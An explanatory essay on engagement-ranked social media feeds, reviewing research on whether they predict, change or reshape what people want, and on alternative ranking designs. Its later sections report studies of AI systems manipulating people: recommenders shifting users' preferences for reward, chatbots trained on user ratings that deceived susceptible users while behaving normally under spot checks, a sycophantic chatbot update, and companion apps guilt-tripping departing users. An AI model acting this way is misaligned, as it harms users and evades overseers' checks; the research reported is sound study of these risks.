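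Paying people to stop using Facebook or Instagram altogether for six weeks has had small effects on how they feel. Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025) ran two experiments before the 2020 US election, with about 35,000 participants (PetaPixel, 2025). People who left Facebook for six weeks scored 0.060 standard deviations better on an index of happiness, depression and anxiety than people who left for only one. The researchers equate this to about 3.8% more people saying that they felt happy "often" instead of "sometimes" (Business Today, 2026). The gain for Instagram was 0.041, but it is no longer statistically significant after correcting for the number of things the researchers tested (Reason, 2025).

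People therefore seem to want $50 or $100 to give up something even though they are, if anything, slightly happier without it. They aren't necessarily mistaken, since a neighbourhood group or news from a cousin abroad may be worth having even if it doesn't cheer anyone up on a given day. Leaving may also have done more good than usual in the weeks before a bitter election. But the result doesn't support the idea that more time on these apps generally makes people feel better.

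### When people say what they want

If clicks are an unreliable guide to what people want, a platform could ask them instead. The usual worry is that they will describe the person they would like to be. The Twitter audit suggests that they may also prefer a feed that favours their own political side. Milli and colleagues took the roughly twenty tweets collected for each participant and made a third feed from the ten that the person rated most highly. This feed was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's, mainly because it contained fewer tweets from the other side and fewer attacks on the reader's own. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before, so people apparently still wanted to see their opponents insulted, even on reflection. However, with only about twenty tweets to draw on, half of them selected for engagement, there may have been few civil tweets from the other side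 to include.

What people say they want can also depend on when they are asked. *Compass* (2026) tested a system that invites people to reflect on what they want while they are watching. Its users spent 58.7% of their watch time on the kinds of video they had said they wanted more of, compared with 21.0% for people who had to leave the feed to change their preferences. This is partly because the system showed its users more of those videos (49.3% of what they saw, against 20.3% for the comparison group). But the videos also made up a larger share of their watch time than of what they were shown, which was barely true of the comparison group, so what they had asked for was more than an aspiration. The system's users also rated their time as better spent, but that difference was small enough to be due to chance.

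Behaviour also depends on circumstances. Lerman describes an experiment called MusicLab, in which people chose among songs by unknown artists, ranked by how often earlier visitors had downloaded them. Songs that happened to do well early rose up the list and attracted more downloads, so downloads reflected a song's position as well as people's tastes. The same song could succeed in one group and fail in another that had started out identical, and its quality was a poor predictor of its popularity.

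### A test of the two feeds

An experiment to settle whether engagement measures what people want would need to have them use both kinds of feed. Researchers could rank each person's feed by engagement for three months and by what that person had said was worthwhile for another three, in random order and without saying which was which. Afterwards they would tell people how long they had spent on each feed and ask them to choose one for the following year. The choice would have to be hard to reverse, so that nobody could pick the more respectable feed and then switch back to the other. People would choose in advance and away from the screen, where they would be less likely to act on impulse.

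If most people chose the engagement feed, knowing how much of their time it took, the argument that people use it by choice would be far stronger. If most chose the other feed and spent less time on it, engagement would have failed as a measure of what they wanted. Researchers would also need to assign whole groups of friends to each condition and ask whether they would rather all leave, because individual choices can't show whether people stay only because their friends do.

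Some people would reject the verdict either way, because they think a moment's enjoyment counts as much as a considered plan. After six months, the feeds might also have changed what a person wants, in which case she would be judging them by tastes they had helped to form.

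## Whether predicting people becomes steering them

Critics who say that platforms steer people often conflate three claims: that a system predicts what people do, that it changes what they do, and that it changes what they want. A company can predict that a woman will buy running shoes without affecting her. An advert changes her behaviour if it leads her to buy shoes she wouldn't otherwise have bought. If a platform shows her so many videos of runners that she comes to want to be one, the platform has changed what she wants. Researchers call this a *preference shift*.

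Evidence that a platform predicts people's behaviour well can count against the claim that it changes their behaviour. If a shoe shop's advert reached only people who were about to buy shoes anyway, the platform's predictions would be excellent, but the advert would not have caused anyone to buy shoes.

### Predicting a purchase and causing one

In 2017 Facebook let advertisers target people by the pages they had liked, but not by personality. Matz, Kosinski and colleagues (2017), in *Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion*, got around this by using likes to infer personality. They had a database of millions of users' likes and scores on a 100-question personality test. People who liked the science-fiction series *Stargate*, for example, tended to be introverted, and those who liked "Making People Laugh" tended to be extraverted.

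The researchers then advertised a British beauty retailer to women in both groups, with some adverts designed for introverts and others for extraverts. The campaign reached 3.1 million women and led to 390 purchases. Matching the advert to a woman's personality made no difference to clicks, but about 15 in every 100,000 women bought something when the advert matched, compared with about 10 in 100,000 when it didn't. That 54% increase would be valuable to a retailer, but it amounted to only five more buyers per 100,000, and more than 99.98% of the women bought nothing either way.

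In a second experiment, on a crossword app, matching adverts to personality raised installations by 31%, mainly among people who prefer the familiar to the new. A third experiment promoted a puzzle game to a mostly introverted audience. The company's usual advert included the words "intense action", while the tailored one read, "How about a puzzle to wind down with?" About 37 in 10,000 people shown the tailored advert installed the game, compared with 32 for the usual one.

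These experiments seem to show that adverts work better when they suit people's personalities. But Facebook's delivery system decided which people in each audience saw which advert. Braun and Schwartz (2024), in *Where A-B Testing Goes Wrong*, explain why this matters with the example of a landscaper who tests two adverts, one about beautiful gardens and one about saving water. The platform shows each advert to the people it expects to respond to it, even during the test. Suppose the response rates are as follows (the numbers are invented):

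| Advert | Nature lovers who respond | Craft fans who respond | Who sees it | Overall response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beautiful gardens | 5% | 2% | 20% nature lovers, 80% craft fans | 2.6% |
| Saving water | 4% | 1% | 80% nature lovers, 20% craft fans | 3.4% |

The advert about saving water appears to perform better overall, although both groups respond better to the other advert. The landscaper can't discover the mistake, because the platform reports only totals and doesn't disclose how it sorted people.

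In 2018, Dean Eckles and colleagues objected that the groups shown different adverts in the personality experiments might not have been comparable. The crossword results give some reason to take this objection seriously. Among people who prefer the familiar, the matching advert reached 18,210 and the mismatched one 8,926. Different budgets might explain the gap, but the two groups may well have differed in more than size.

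*Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments* (Burtch, Moakler and colleagues, 2025) measured how common the problem is. Meta offers advertisers two kinds of test. In a *lift test*, Meta randomly chooses some users who can't see the campaign. The auction runs as usual for them, but if the advert wins, Meta removes it just before display and shows the runner-up. The A/B test has no such group. Meta randomly decides which advert each person is eligible to see, then its delivery system searches for the best audience for each advert.

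The researchers compared the groups in 3,204 lift tests and 181,890 A/B tests on 86 characteristics, including the 72 numbers in the user embedding that Meta uses to rank adverts. In the A/B tests, 22% of the differences were large enough to matter by a common standard, compared with 0.16% in the lift tests. Four of the five researchers work for Meta at least part-time, and they defend uneven delivery as useful to advertisers, who want to know how an advert will perform with targeting. But their figures support the critics' complaint about what outsiders can learn from these tests.

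Many researchers seem to have missed the problem. *On the Persistent Mischaracterization of Google and Facebook A/B Tests* (Boegershausen, Cornil and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 133 published studies and found that most were wrongly presented as randomised experiments. The problem persists in *Ad-based social media interventions increase belief accuracy and generate pro-social opinions*, which acknowledges that Meta's system apparently didn't distribute the study's adverts at random.

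Adverts can still work, and a lift test can establish that a campaign caused purchases. There is weaker evidence that matching adverts to personality caused the extra purchases. The uneven delivery better supports the first claim, because it shows that Meta's system sorts people by expected response even when an advertiser only wants a fair comparison.

### What personal data adds to persuasion

Researchers who study chatbots can avoid this problem by assigning people to conversations themselves. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 people debate either another person or GPT-4, an OpenAI model, for ten minutes. Some opponents received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. When GPT-4 had this information, the odds that participants agreed more with their opponent after the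 debate were 81% higher than when they debated a human without it.

The study originally reported that GPT-4 also did significantly better with the facts than without them. In September 2026, *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) withdrew that finding because of a calculation error. The correction still estimates that the facts raised the odds by 49%, but the plausible range runs from slightly lower odds to more than double.

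A much larger study, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, suggests that the advantage is small. Its experiments covered 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. Without personal information, a conversation moved people's opinions by an average of 8.5 points on a 100-point scale. Giving the model information about the person, such as their initial opinion and their reasons for it, added only 0.43 points. The researchers tried several methods of personalisation, and none added more than one point.

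Telling a model to concentrate on facts and evidence increased its persuasive effect by 2.3 points compared with simply telling it to be persuasive. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. A month after talking to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, people retained between 36% and 42% of the original change in their views.

One of the methods turned prediction into steering quite directly. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a second model to predict how much each possible reply would change someone's opinion. At every turn, the chatbot produced at least 12 replies and sent the one predicted to be most persuasive. This is much like ranking a feed by predicted opinion change instead of likes. Choosing replies this way moved opinions a further 2.3 points for the open models they tested, but only about 0.6 for the leading commercial ones. Predicting how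 someone will respond to a particular argument may therefore be more useful than knowing their age or party.

Smaller studies have had mixed results. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026), charity appeals tailored to the reader raised more money than generic ones in one study but not in the other. Appeals tailored to the wrong kind of person did worse than generic ones. If adverts work the same way, part of the gap that Matz and colleagues found may have come from mismatched adverts putting people off. In *Sensed but Not Told* (2026), a chatbot's conversational style changed how much people trusted it but did not consistently change how much they gave.

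Chatbots seem to be about as persuasive as people, on average. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) combined studies that compared the two directly and found almost no average difference, though results varied a great deal between studies. Chatbots can still have substantial effects. A think-tank summary, AEI's *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion*, describes an experiment in which about six minutes with a chatbot that favoured Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, about four times the average effect of political adverts tested in 2016 and 2020. Similar experiments in Canada and Poland found shifts of about ten points. However, the participants had agreed to the conversation, whereas most people scroll past a political advert.

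The clearest evidence that a system can change what people choose comes from a shopping experiment. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 frequent ebook readers to choose an ebook to receive. The researchers randomly marked a fifth of the catalogue as sponsored, so people who ignored the promotion would choose a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

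| How the system promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in identifying promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

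Replacing the search engine with a chatbot made little difference until the researchers told the chatbot to persuade people. The warning and labels then had no statistically significant effect on people's choices. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* reports a similar result for political adverts on Facebook.

It is less clear that the shoppers ended up with books they didn't want. Afterwards, Salvi and colleagues offered everyone a dollar in exchange for the book. People whom the chatbot had persuaded kept their books about as often as the others. When they learned which books the chatbot had promoted, the share who kept theirs fell by about five percentage points, compared with one point among those who had used the search engine. But only about a third had kept their books even before learning this. Most participants evidently didn't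 care much which book they got, and people may be harder to steer when the choice matters more to them, as with a mortgage.

### Why a recommender might gain by changing people

An advertiser usually wants one purchase, whereas a feed selects content for the same person every day. If designers train the feed with rewards that depend on what she does over months, it can get more reward by changing what she wants.

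Suppose the woman on the bus wants heron videos on 60% of her visits and dog videos on the other 40%, and the feed can't tell in advance which she will want. A system that considers only the next visit shows her herons every time and is right on 60 visits out of 100. Now suppose that dog videos are habit-forming, and that after 40 visits of seeing only dogs she would want them 90% of the time. A system that always shows her dogs is right on only 16 of the first 40 visits, but on 54 of the next 60. Its total of 70 is higher than the first system's 60 because showing her what she wanted less often at first changed what she wanted later.

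A recommender system can learn to change people's tastes without being told to. Engineers can train it by *reinforcement learning*, in which a system learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible, and use engagement over a long period as the reward. If changing people's tastes brings in more reward, training will favour it. Making a user more predictable increases the reward because the system then shows them fewer posts that don't engage them. *Estimating and Penalizing Preference Shift in Recommender Systems* (2021) gives this as an example of manipulative behaviour by a recommender.

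In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Carroll, Dragan and colleagues give other reasons why some tastes may be more profitable than others. Some tastes may have more content to satisfy them, or people with strong tastes may engage more than people with mild ones. They note that companies including YouTube and Meta have worked on reinforcement learning for recommendations.

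X's published ranking formula is short-sighted in this sense because it adds up predicted responses to a single post. That removes the incentive to give up responses now to get more later, but people's preferences can still shift. If a short-sighted feed showed the woman herons every day, she might lose interest in dogs even though the system gained nothing from the change.

### Holding a recommender within a trusted range

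Carroll and colleagues propose that designers estimate these shifts before they release a system. Their method has four steps:

1. Collect records of what a recommender showed people and what they chose.
2. Train a model to infer each person's changing preferences from those choices. This requires an assumption about how preferences lead to choices, such as that people usually, but not always, pick what they like best.
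3. Simulate the new recommender. The model estimates what a person wants now, the recommender offers some items, and the model predicts which one the person will pick. Add that choice to the person's history and repeat.
4. Compare the simulated preferences with changes that the designers have reason to trust.

The last step is the hardest, because people's tastes also change for good reasons. Carroll and colleagues avoid having to define a good change by choosing some "safe" reference points and treating a recommender with more suspicion the further it moves people's preferences away from them. These reference points include the person's original preferences and the way those preferences would have developed under random recommendations, which they call "natural" shifts.

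They measure the distance by comparing how much a person values each chosen item now with how much that person would have valued it under the safe preferences. Suppose the woman now values an argument about nurses' pay at 0.9 but would have valued it at 0.1 before she started using the feed. That item adds 0.8 to the distance. A heron photo she values at 0.8 now and would have valued at 0.7 then adds 0.1.

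To keep a system within the trusted range, they include the same comparison in its reward:

**reward = value to the person now + value by original preferences + value by natural preferences**

The two extra terms penalise a system that satisfies only the tastes it has created. The table gives average totals from their simulations:

| Value of the chosen items, judged by | Short-sighted system | Long-run system | Long-run system with the extra terms |
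|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences at the time | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Original preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Natural preferences | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The ordinary long-run system achieved the most engagement, but only by changing users so much that their original selves would have got nothing from what they later chose. The extra terms largely corrected this. Carroll and colleagues describe the resulting loss of engagement as slight, but it was about 8% compared with the short-sighted system and about 30% compared with the ordinary long-run system. A company that rejects a break reminder to protect its core metrics is unlikely to accept a 30% loss voluntarily.

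A real company can't observe people's preferences directly, so the researchers also tested the method using preferences that their model inferred from choices. The method still ranked the systems in the right order, but it overestimated the worst one's combined score, giving 7.17 when the true figure was 3.36. A company that relied on these estimates could therefore badly underestimate a problem.

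All the users were simulated. The researchers programmed them to drift towards preferences that were easier to satisfy, and deliberately created a setting in which a system could gain by changing them. The results show that a system will exploit such an opportunity and that the researchers' method can detect when it does. They don't show that real feeds offer the same opportunity. Carroll and colleagues say that nobody had yet measured how much manipulative influence on preferences occurs in practice.

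The safe reference points are also debatable. Random recommendations are a strange baseline for what is natural, since hardly anyone would spend months on a random feed. A system that stayed close to people's original tastes might have kept Ellie House from the series that helped her realise she was bisexual. The researchers accept that their method will flag some harmless changes, but think it is better to investigate too many changes than too few.

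Platforms could check for one sign of steering by keeping a random group of people on a chronological feed for a year and seeing whether everyone else became easier to predict by comparison.

### Switching X's algorithm on and off

In the summer of 2023, users of X could choose between a feed ranked by its algorithm and a chronological one. For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) paid American users to spend seven weeks on a randomly assigned feed, and 4,965 of them completed the final survey. About a quarter had previously used the chronological feed, so the experiment could measure the effects of switching the algorithm on as well as off.

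| Change compared with people who stayed on the same feed, in percentage points | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Used X at least as much as before | +5.2 | −1.6 |
| Prioritised issues that Republicans consider important | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Called the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Had a negative view of Ukraine's president | +7.4 | −0.8 |
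| Followed conservative accounts | +3.7 | +0.2 |

All the effects in the first column are statistically significant, and none in the second are. Switching the algorithm on moved people's political views in a conservative direction, but switching it off didn't move them back.

The likely reason is that people kept following the accounts the algorithm had introduced them to. The algorithm showed them more conservative posts and more posts by political activists, and fewer from news organisations. People who had switched to the algorithm then followed more conservative activists. On a chronological feed, they would see 60% more posts by conservative accounts than people who had never switched.

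On X, someone who turns off the algorithm may still follow accounts that it helped to choose. This complicates the reassuring assumption in Mollabagher and Naghizadeh's model that something always pulls people back towards their original opinions.

The result may also explain an earlier one. During the 2020 US election, researchers working with Meta replaced participants' ranked Facebook and Instagram feeds with chronological ones. The participants used the apps less, but their political attitudes didn't detectably change. Because they had already been using ranked feeds, the experiment tested only whether any effects of ranking wore off, and doesn't show that ranking has no effect on opinions.

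The X experiment has limitations. People who had chosen the chronological feed may differ from other users in ways that made them easier to influence. Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for age, education and similar characteristics, but couldn't adjust for personality. Most participants' compliance was self-reported. The changes seem to have come from Republicans and independents, with Democrats largely unaffected. Neither party identification nor hostility towards the other party changed. A platform with a different owner, or X in a different year, might have had other effects.

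Even so, this is the best field evidence that a feed can change what people want, at least if that includes what they want their government to prioritise. It isn't evidence that X's algorithm gained by changing them. A newspaper can also change its readers' priorities, and few people would call that steering unless the editor intended it. But newspaper readers can usually tell which way their paper leans, whereas someone on X might think she is simply seeing what is popular.

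Gauthier and colleagues describe an experiment that used a browser extension, rather than X's own algorithm, to move posts expressing anti-democratic attitudes or hostility to political opponents up or down people's feeds on X. This changed how people felt about the other party. A company could therefore influence such feelings by ranking posts differently, whether or not it means to.

### Chatbots that learn from approval

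A chatbot can adapt every sentence to the person reading it, rather than only selecting from what other people have written. Developers can also train it on whether people approve of its answers. That should make it more helpful, but people sometimes approve of answers that are bad for them.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train chatbots on ratings from simulated users, some of whom rewarded harmful answers. The chatbots learned to manipulate and deceive these users to get better ratings. In one conversation, a chatbot acting as a therapist encouraged a fictional recovering addict to take methamphetamine to get through his working week.

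More worryingly, chatbots learned to do this even when only 2% of the simulated users were susceptible. They identified those users from the conversation and behaved normally with everybody else, so a company that checked a random sample of conversations could easily miss the problem. Extra safety training and automatic filters helped in some cases but led to subtler manipulation in others. As in the recommender experiments, the users were simulated, so the study shows that this kind of training can produce manipulation, but not how often it does so in real products.

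OpenAI had a milder version of the problem with real users. On 25 April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT noticeably more flattering, and it began to withdraw the update three days later. OpenAI said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward, which had been keeping flattery in check. Before the release, some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but users who tried the new version in A/B tests seemed to like it, so OpenAI went ahead.

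The episode is good evidence that training a widely used chatbot on user approval can change how it treats people, though OpenAI changed several things at once and couldn't attribute the flattery to the ratings alone. It doesn't show how three days of flattery affected users.

In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Myra Cheng and colleagues had people discuss personal conflicts with either a flattering chatbot or a less flattering one. Those who used the flattering one became more convinced that they were in the right and less willing to make up with the other person. They also rated its answers more highly and were more willing to use it again. A company that trained on those ratings would reward the chatbot for answers that make people less likely to apologise.

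Some companion apps, which offer conversation with an artificial friend or partner, discourage people from leaving. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, Julian De Freitas and colleagues (2025) examined 1,200 goodbyes on six popular apps. In roughly 40% of cases, the companion responded with a tactic such as making the user feel guilty, hinting at something they would miss or ignoring the goodbye. One of the six, a wellbeing app, didn't do this, so the technology doesn't make the behaviour inevitable.

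The researchers then tested these tactics on 3,300 American adults. The most effective ones increased engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times. People stayed because they were curious or annoyed, not because they were enjoying themselves, and some wrote back only to object. The same tactics also made people more likely to say they would stop using the app. The guilt trip would do well in an A/B test that measured conversation length, although it might lose the company customers later.

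### How far each claim holds

There is strong evidence that these systems can identify people who are somewhat more likely than others to respond, but not that they can predict what a particular person will do. Almost none of the women who saw the beauty retailer's adverts bought anything, even when the advert was a good match.

There is also strong evidence that systems can change behaviour, the best of it from randomised experiments. But the size of the effect depends heavily on what is at stake, and knowing more about a person has usually added less than critics and advertisers suppose. Without any profile of its customers, the shopping chatbot nearly tripled how often they chose sponsored books. Limits on personal data would therefore leave much of this influence in place.

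The third claim has the weakest support. X's algorithm changed some people's political priorities in seven weeks, and a conversation with a chatbot can still affect opinions a month later. Neither result shows that a commercial system has learned to reshape people because that makes them more profitable. Systems reliably learn to do this in simulations, and companies already use the kind of training that could produce it. It remains a well-founded worry, and outsiders don't have the data to find out whether any commercial system does this.

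## Design that does not rank by engagement alone

A company can change what its feed promotes without first finding out whether the feed changes what people want. It can add other measurements to the ranking formula, let people specify what they want to see, change the default settings, or reward its staff for different results. All of these have drawbacks, and most companies will want to know beforehand how much engagement they would lose.

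The simplest change is to show posts in chronological order. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) describes the 2020 election experiment in which some Facebook and Instagram users got chronological feeds. Over three months, time spent fell by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram. Users also saw a larger share of posts from untrustworthy sources (70% larger on Facebook), partly because the usual ranking had taken quality into account as well as engagement. Most designers therefore keep the ranking formula and change its inputs.

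### Asking people which posts were worth it

The paper by Cunningham and colleagues came out of a workshop with staff from seven large platforms. Five of the seven already used surveys about individual posts, with questions such as whether a post was worth the reader's time. Few people answer, so the companies train a model on the answers they get and use it to predict what everyone else would say. They can then add the prediction to the formula:

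**score = engagement score + weight × predicted chance of calling the post worthwhile**

Suppose four posts could go at the top of the nurse's feed. The engagement scores for the columnist and heron posts come from the earlier example with X's August weights, and the other numbers are invented.

| Post | Engagement score | Chance she calls it worthwhile | Added at a weight of 0.2 | New score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
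| Columnist on nurses' pay | 0.197 | 15% | 0.030 | 0.227 |
| Spot-the-difference puzzle | 0.160 | 30% | 0.060 | 0.220 |
| Heron photo | 0.122 | 70% | 0.140 | **0.262** |
| Guide to sleeping after night shifts | 0.070 | 80% | 0.160 | 0.230 |

The heron moves from third place to first and the sleep guide from last to second. She will probably reply less, since she is much more likely to reply to the columnist. The order also depends on the weight somebody chooses. At 0.1 the columnist would stay on top, and at 0.6 the sleep guide would beat the heron.

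Real predictions are much less confident than these. One platform said its predictions typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with people's actual answers. If people call half of all posts worthwhile, a well-calibrated model with that correlation would put most posts between about 40% and 60%. If it predicted 60% for the heron and 40% for the columnist, a weight of 0.2 would leave the columnist first, by 0.277 to 0.242. To put the heron first, the company would need a better model or nearly twice the weight.

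Asking whether a post was "worth your time" sets a low bar, and people rate most posts 4 or 5 out of 5, so YouTube has offered answers that run up to "absolutely outstanding". Still, when Facebook used predicted "worth your time" answers to rank political posts in a 15-day test in 2020, views of misinformation fell by 12%. Several platforms told the workshop that at least one of their survey predictions was correlated with users staying long term, but Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence for this.

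There is more evidence about quality ratings, such as whether a post is clickbait or spam, which are the same for every viewer. Facebook removed several quality terms from its ranking formula for a random group of users. After a month, these users were seeing about 0.4% more posts than other users, but after two years they were less active. YouTube demoted videos it classed as trashy or tabloid-style. Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but by three months it had recovered and passed that of a comparison group.

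A team that judged either change by a two-week test would have drawn the wrong conclusion. These may be favourable examples, since companies have little reason to publicise a quality measure that permanently lost them users. But they show that an initial fall in engagement need not last.

### Posts that opposed groups both like

Recommender systems can also rank posts by approval from people who usually disagree, which designers call *bridging*. Suppose 90% of Democrats and 10% of Republicans approve of one post, and 45% of each party approve of a second. If the parties are equal in size, the first post has more overall approval (50% against 45%). A simple bridging formula multiplies the two parties' approval rates, which gives 0.09 for the first post and about 0.20 for the second, so the second ranks higher.

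Facebook found in a 2020 study that comments which drew a politically mixed audience tended to be much higher quality. X uses a similar principle to decide which of its users' fact-checking notes to display.

Stray and colleagues tested a version of bridging in their Prosocial Ranking Challenge, the six-month experiment on Facebook, X and Reddit. A language model predicted whether average Republicans and average Democrats would both find a political post valuable, and the feed replaced other political posts with ones that passed. The effect on hostility between the parties was too small to distinguish from chance, and people spent less time on X.

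Two of the other four alternatives did better. One ranked constructive posts higher and insults and outrage lower, which reduced hostility slightly without making people's reported experiences significantly worse. The other added news from reliable sources and reduced hostility by about as much, but people reported worse experiences. Across all five, the gap between how warmly people felt towards their own party and the other one shrank by about 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. Stray and colleagues could change feeds only on desktop computers. A platform that changed everybody's feed might see a larger effect, because politicians and journalists would adapt what they post.

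Bridging also has a drawback that engagement figures don't show. Approval across groups is a reasonable sign that a post isn't gratuitously hostile, but it is a poor guide to whether the post is right. For example, a post calling for the abolition of slavery would have scored badly in the United States of 1850.

### Reordering political posts on X

Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, report the browser-extension experiment they ran, which Gauthier and colleagues also describe. *Science* published the study in 2025. In the summer of 2024, 1,256 American Democrats and Republicans used X for ten days with the extension installed. A language model checked each political post for eight features, including hostility to opponents and support for political violence, and flagged posts with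 at least four of them.

The extension changed nothing for the first three days. Over the next seven, it moved flagged posts far down some people's feeds and added extra flagged posts to other people's feeds. Each of these two groups had its own control group.

| Result, compared with the control group | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth towards the other party afterwards (0–100) | +2.1 | −2.5 |
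| Anger while using the feed (0–100) | −5.1 | +5.1 |
| Sadness while using the feed (0–100) | −3.7 | +4.4 |

Two points is a small change, but American partisans took about three years to grow that much colder towards each other. The effects on anger and sadness didn't last until the final survey. In the 2024 version of the paper, Piccardi and colleagues report no significant change in time spent, likes or reposts. Their estimates for likes and reposts were slightly lower among people who saw fewer hostile posts, so a larger experiment might have found a small drop.

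A longer experiment on Bluesky, a social network that lets outsiders build feeds, also suggests that a calmer feed needn't drive people away. Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026) describes how William Brady and colleagues randomly assigned 2,000 users to one of three feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 election. One ranked posts by engagement, one was chronological, and one gave less prominence to the most extreme accounts without assessing what any post said. People with the third feed saw less toxic and political material than those with the engagement-ranked feed, and said they enjoyed Bluesky more.

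Northwestern Institute for Policy Research's *A Detox for Social Media* reports that, compared with the chronological feed, the engagement feed increased moral outrage and political content by roughly 37% before the election and nearly 80% after it. But the researchers had built the engagement feed to imitate large platforms' feeds. A formula to which a company had added quality terms over several years might have done less damage and been harder to improve on.

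### Telling the feed what to do

People can also specify what they want to see in a feed. Meta's *User Control* lists tools for choosing topics, a tab for friends' posts, and custom feeds on Threads, Meta's text-based network. In October 2026, Facebook began accepting requests in people's own words.

Trattner (2026), in *You've Changed. Shouldn't Your Algorithm?*, asks what happens when a person's request to a recommender system conflicts with what they do next. He imagines someone who reads about a serious illness for two weeks while a friend waits for test results. The results are reassuring, but the feed keeps showing posts about the illness. Facebook says it combines people's instructions with its existing signals, so if a nurse asks for fewer arguments about pay and then stops to read one, her behaviour may still count against her request.

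Designers can settle such conflicts in advance by deciding how much weight an instruction gets and how long it lasts. On Threads, a request expires after three days, according to PPC Land's *Meta lets Threads users boss the algorithm around for three days*. That is long enough for someone following a football final but too short for someone trying to give up gambling. Instagram's topic controls reached its main feed in June 2026, but *You can personalize your Instagram algorithm now* (Bell, 2026) notes that people can't use them to ask for more posts from accounts they follow. The omission is odd because following an account is one of the clearest instructions a person can give.

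Platforms at the workshop reported that no more than a few per cent of people use most controls, though one platform had raised participation as much as tenfold with techniques such as prompts and more visible buttons.

Even people who want control can find it hard to say what they want. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (Popowski, Wu and colleagues, 2026), 400 people described their ideal Bluesky feed. An AI interviewer then asked some of them what the feed was for and which posts they would find annoying. Of those interviewed, 48% preferred the feed built from the interview, 29% the one built from their first description, and 23% had no preference. People who revised their descriptions without an interviewer were almost evenly split between their first and second feeds, so the questions seem to have helped more than the extra time.

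Trials of other controls have been encouraging but mostly small:

- In *CTRL-Rec* (2025), 19 users of the film site Letterboxd could steer recommendations in ordinary language. They rated their satisfaction at 5.7 on average, compared with 4.9 without the control. They liked 16% of the films it suggested, against 14%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.
- In a 53-day trial described in *Beyond Centralization* (2026), people clicked on 65–67% of standard recommendations and about 62% of more varied ones. They preferred personalisation as the default and variety as something they could switch on.
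- Goyal, Choi and Chandrasekharan (2025), in *PILOT*, had ten people compare three sets of feed controls. Seven found that the system had wrongly guessed why they reacted to a post. Quick reactions also created what the researchers call "preference debt", meaning old rules that people later had to clean up.

High satisfaction doesn't prove that a user control works. In their paper on human values, Stray and colleagues cite research showing that placebo controls, which change nothing, can increase satisfaction, and that people may not notice large effects of real controls. A good trial would therefore give some participants a placebo control.

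### Defaults and stopping points

Because so few people change their settings, a company can often achieve more by changing the default than by offering an optional setting. Cunningham and colleagues quote a Meta document about hiding the number of likes on posts. Only 0.72% of people turned this on themselves, but 35% left it on when it was the default.

The size of the effect helps explain why Instagram's managers worried about turning the break reminder on for 13-year-olds. But as with that reminder, neither figure shows what people want.

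Stopping points instead give people a chance to reconsider. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, a perfectly timed one would spare the woman on the bus the last four of her 14 posts, which she viewed only on impulse. Her visit would be worth 5 to her instead of 1, and the company would lose four posts' worth of adverts. But if the posts were so moreish that she had stopped opening the app, the stopping point would gain the company ten views per visit, because visits would be worthwhile to her again. The model leaves out the annoyance of badly timed interruptions, which real apps can't avoid.

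A gentler option is to let people decide when they want recommendations. *SwitchTube* (2026) tested three versions of an app for watching YouTube: one with recommendations, one without, and one that let people switch between the two. People were most satisfied when they could switch. They were also more satisfied without recommendations than with them always on, which the researchers hadn't expected.

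Friction can protect other people as well. *Able, Allowed, Should* (Margaret S., 2018) describes a guard that Facebook offered for profile pictures in India, where some women feared that strangers would misuse their photos. By Facebook's figures, the guard's visual marker alone made others 75% less likely to copy a picture.

A recommender can undo or redirect a well-meant change, because it learns from how people respond. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) describes a large field experiment with a temporary campaign for social good. The system learned from people's reactions to the campaign and adjusted their feeds, which made the platform more engaging even after the campaign ended. Designers therefore need to keep measuring a new feature's effects after it has achieved its immediate purpose.

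### What teams are rewarded for

A survey term won't last long in the ranking formula if managers judge every change by time spent. Cunningham and colleagues point out that a company can set goals for the whole company, for a team over six to twelve months, for a feature's launch test over a week or two, and for the ranking formula. YouTube's demotion of tabloid-style videos would have failed a launch test based on watch time, so the company had to be willing to wait for longer-term results.

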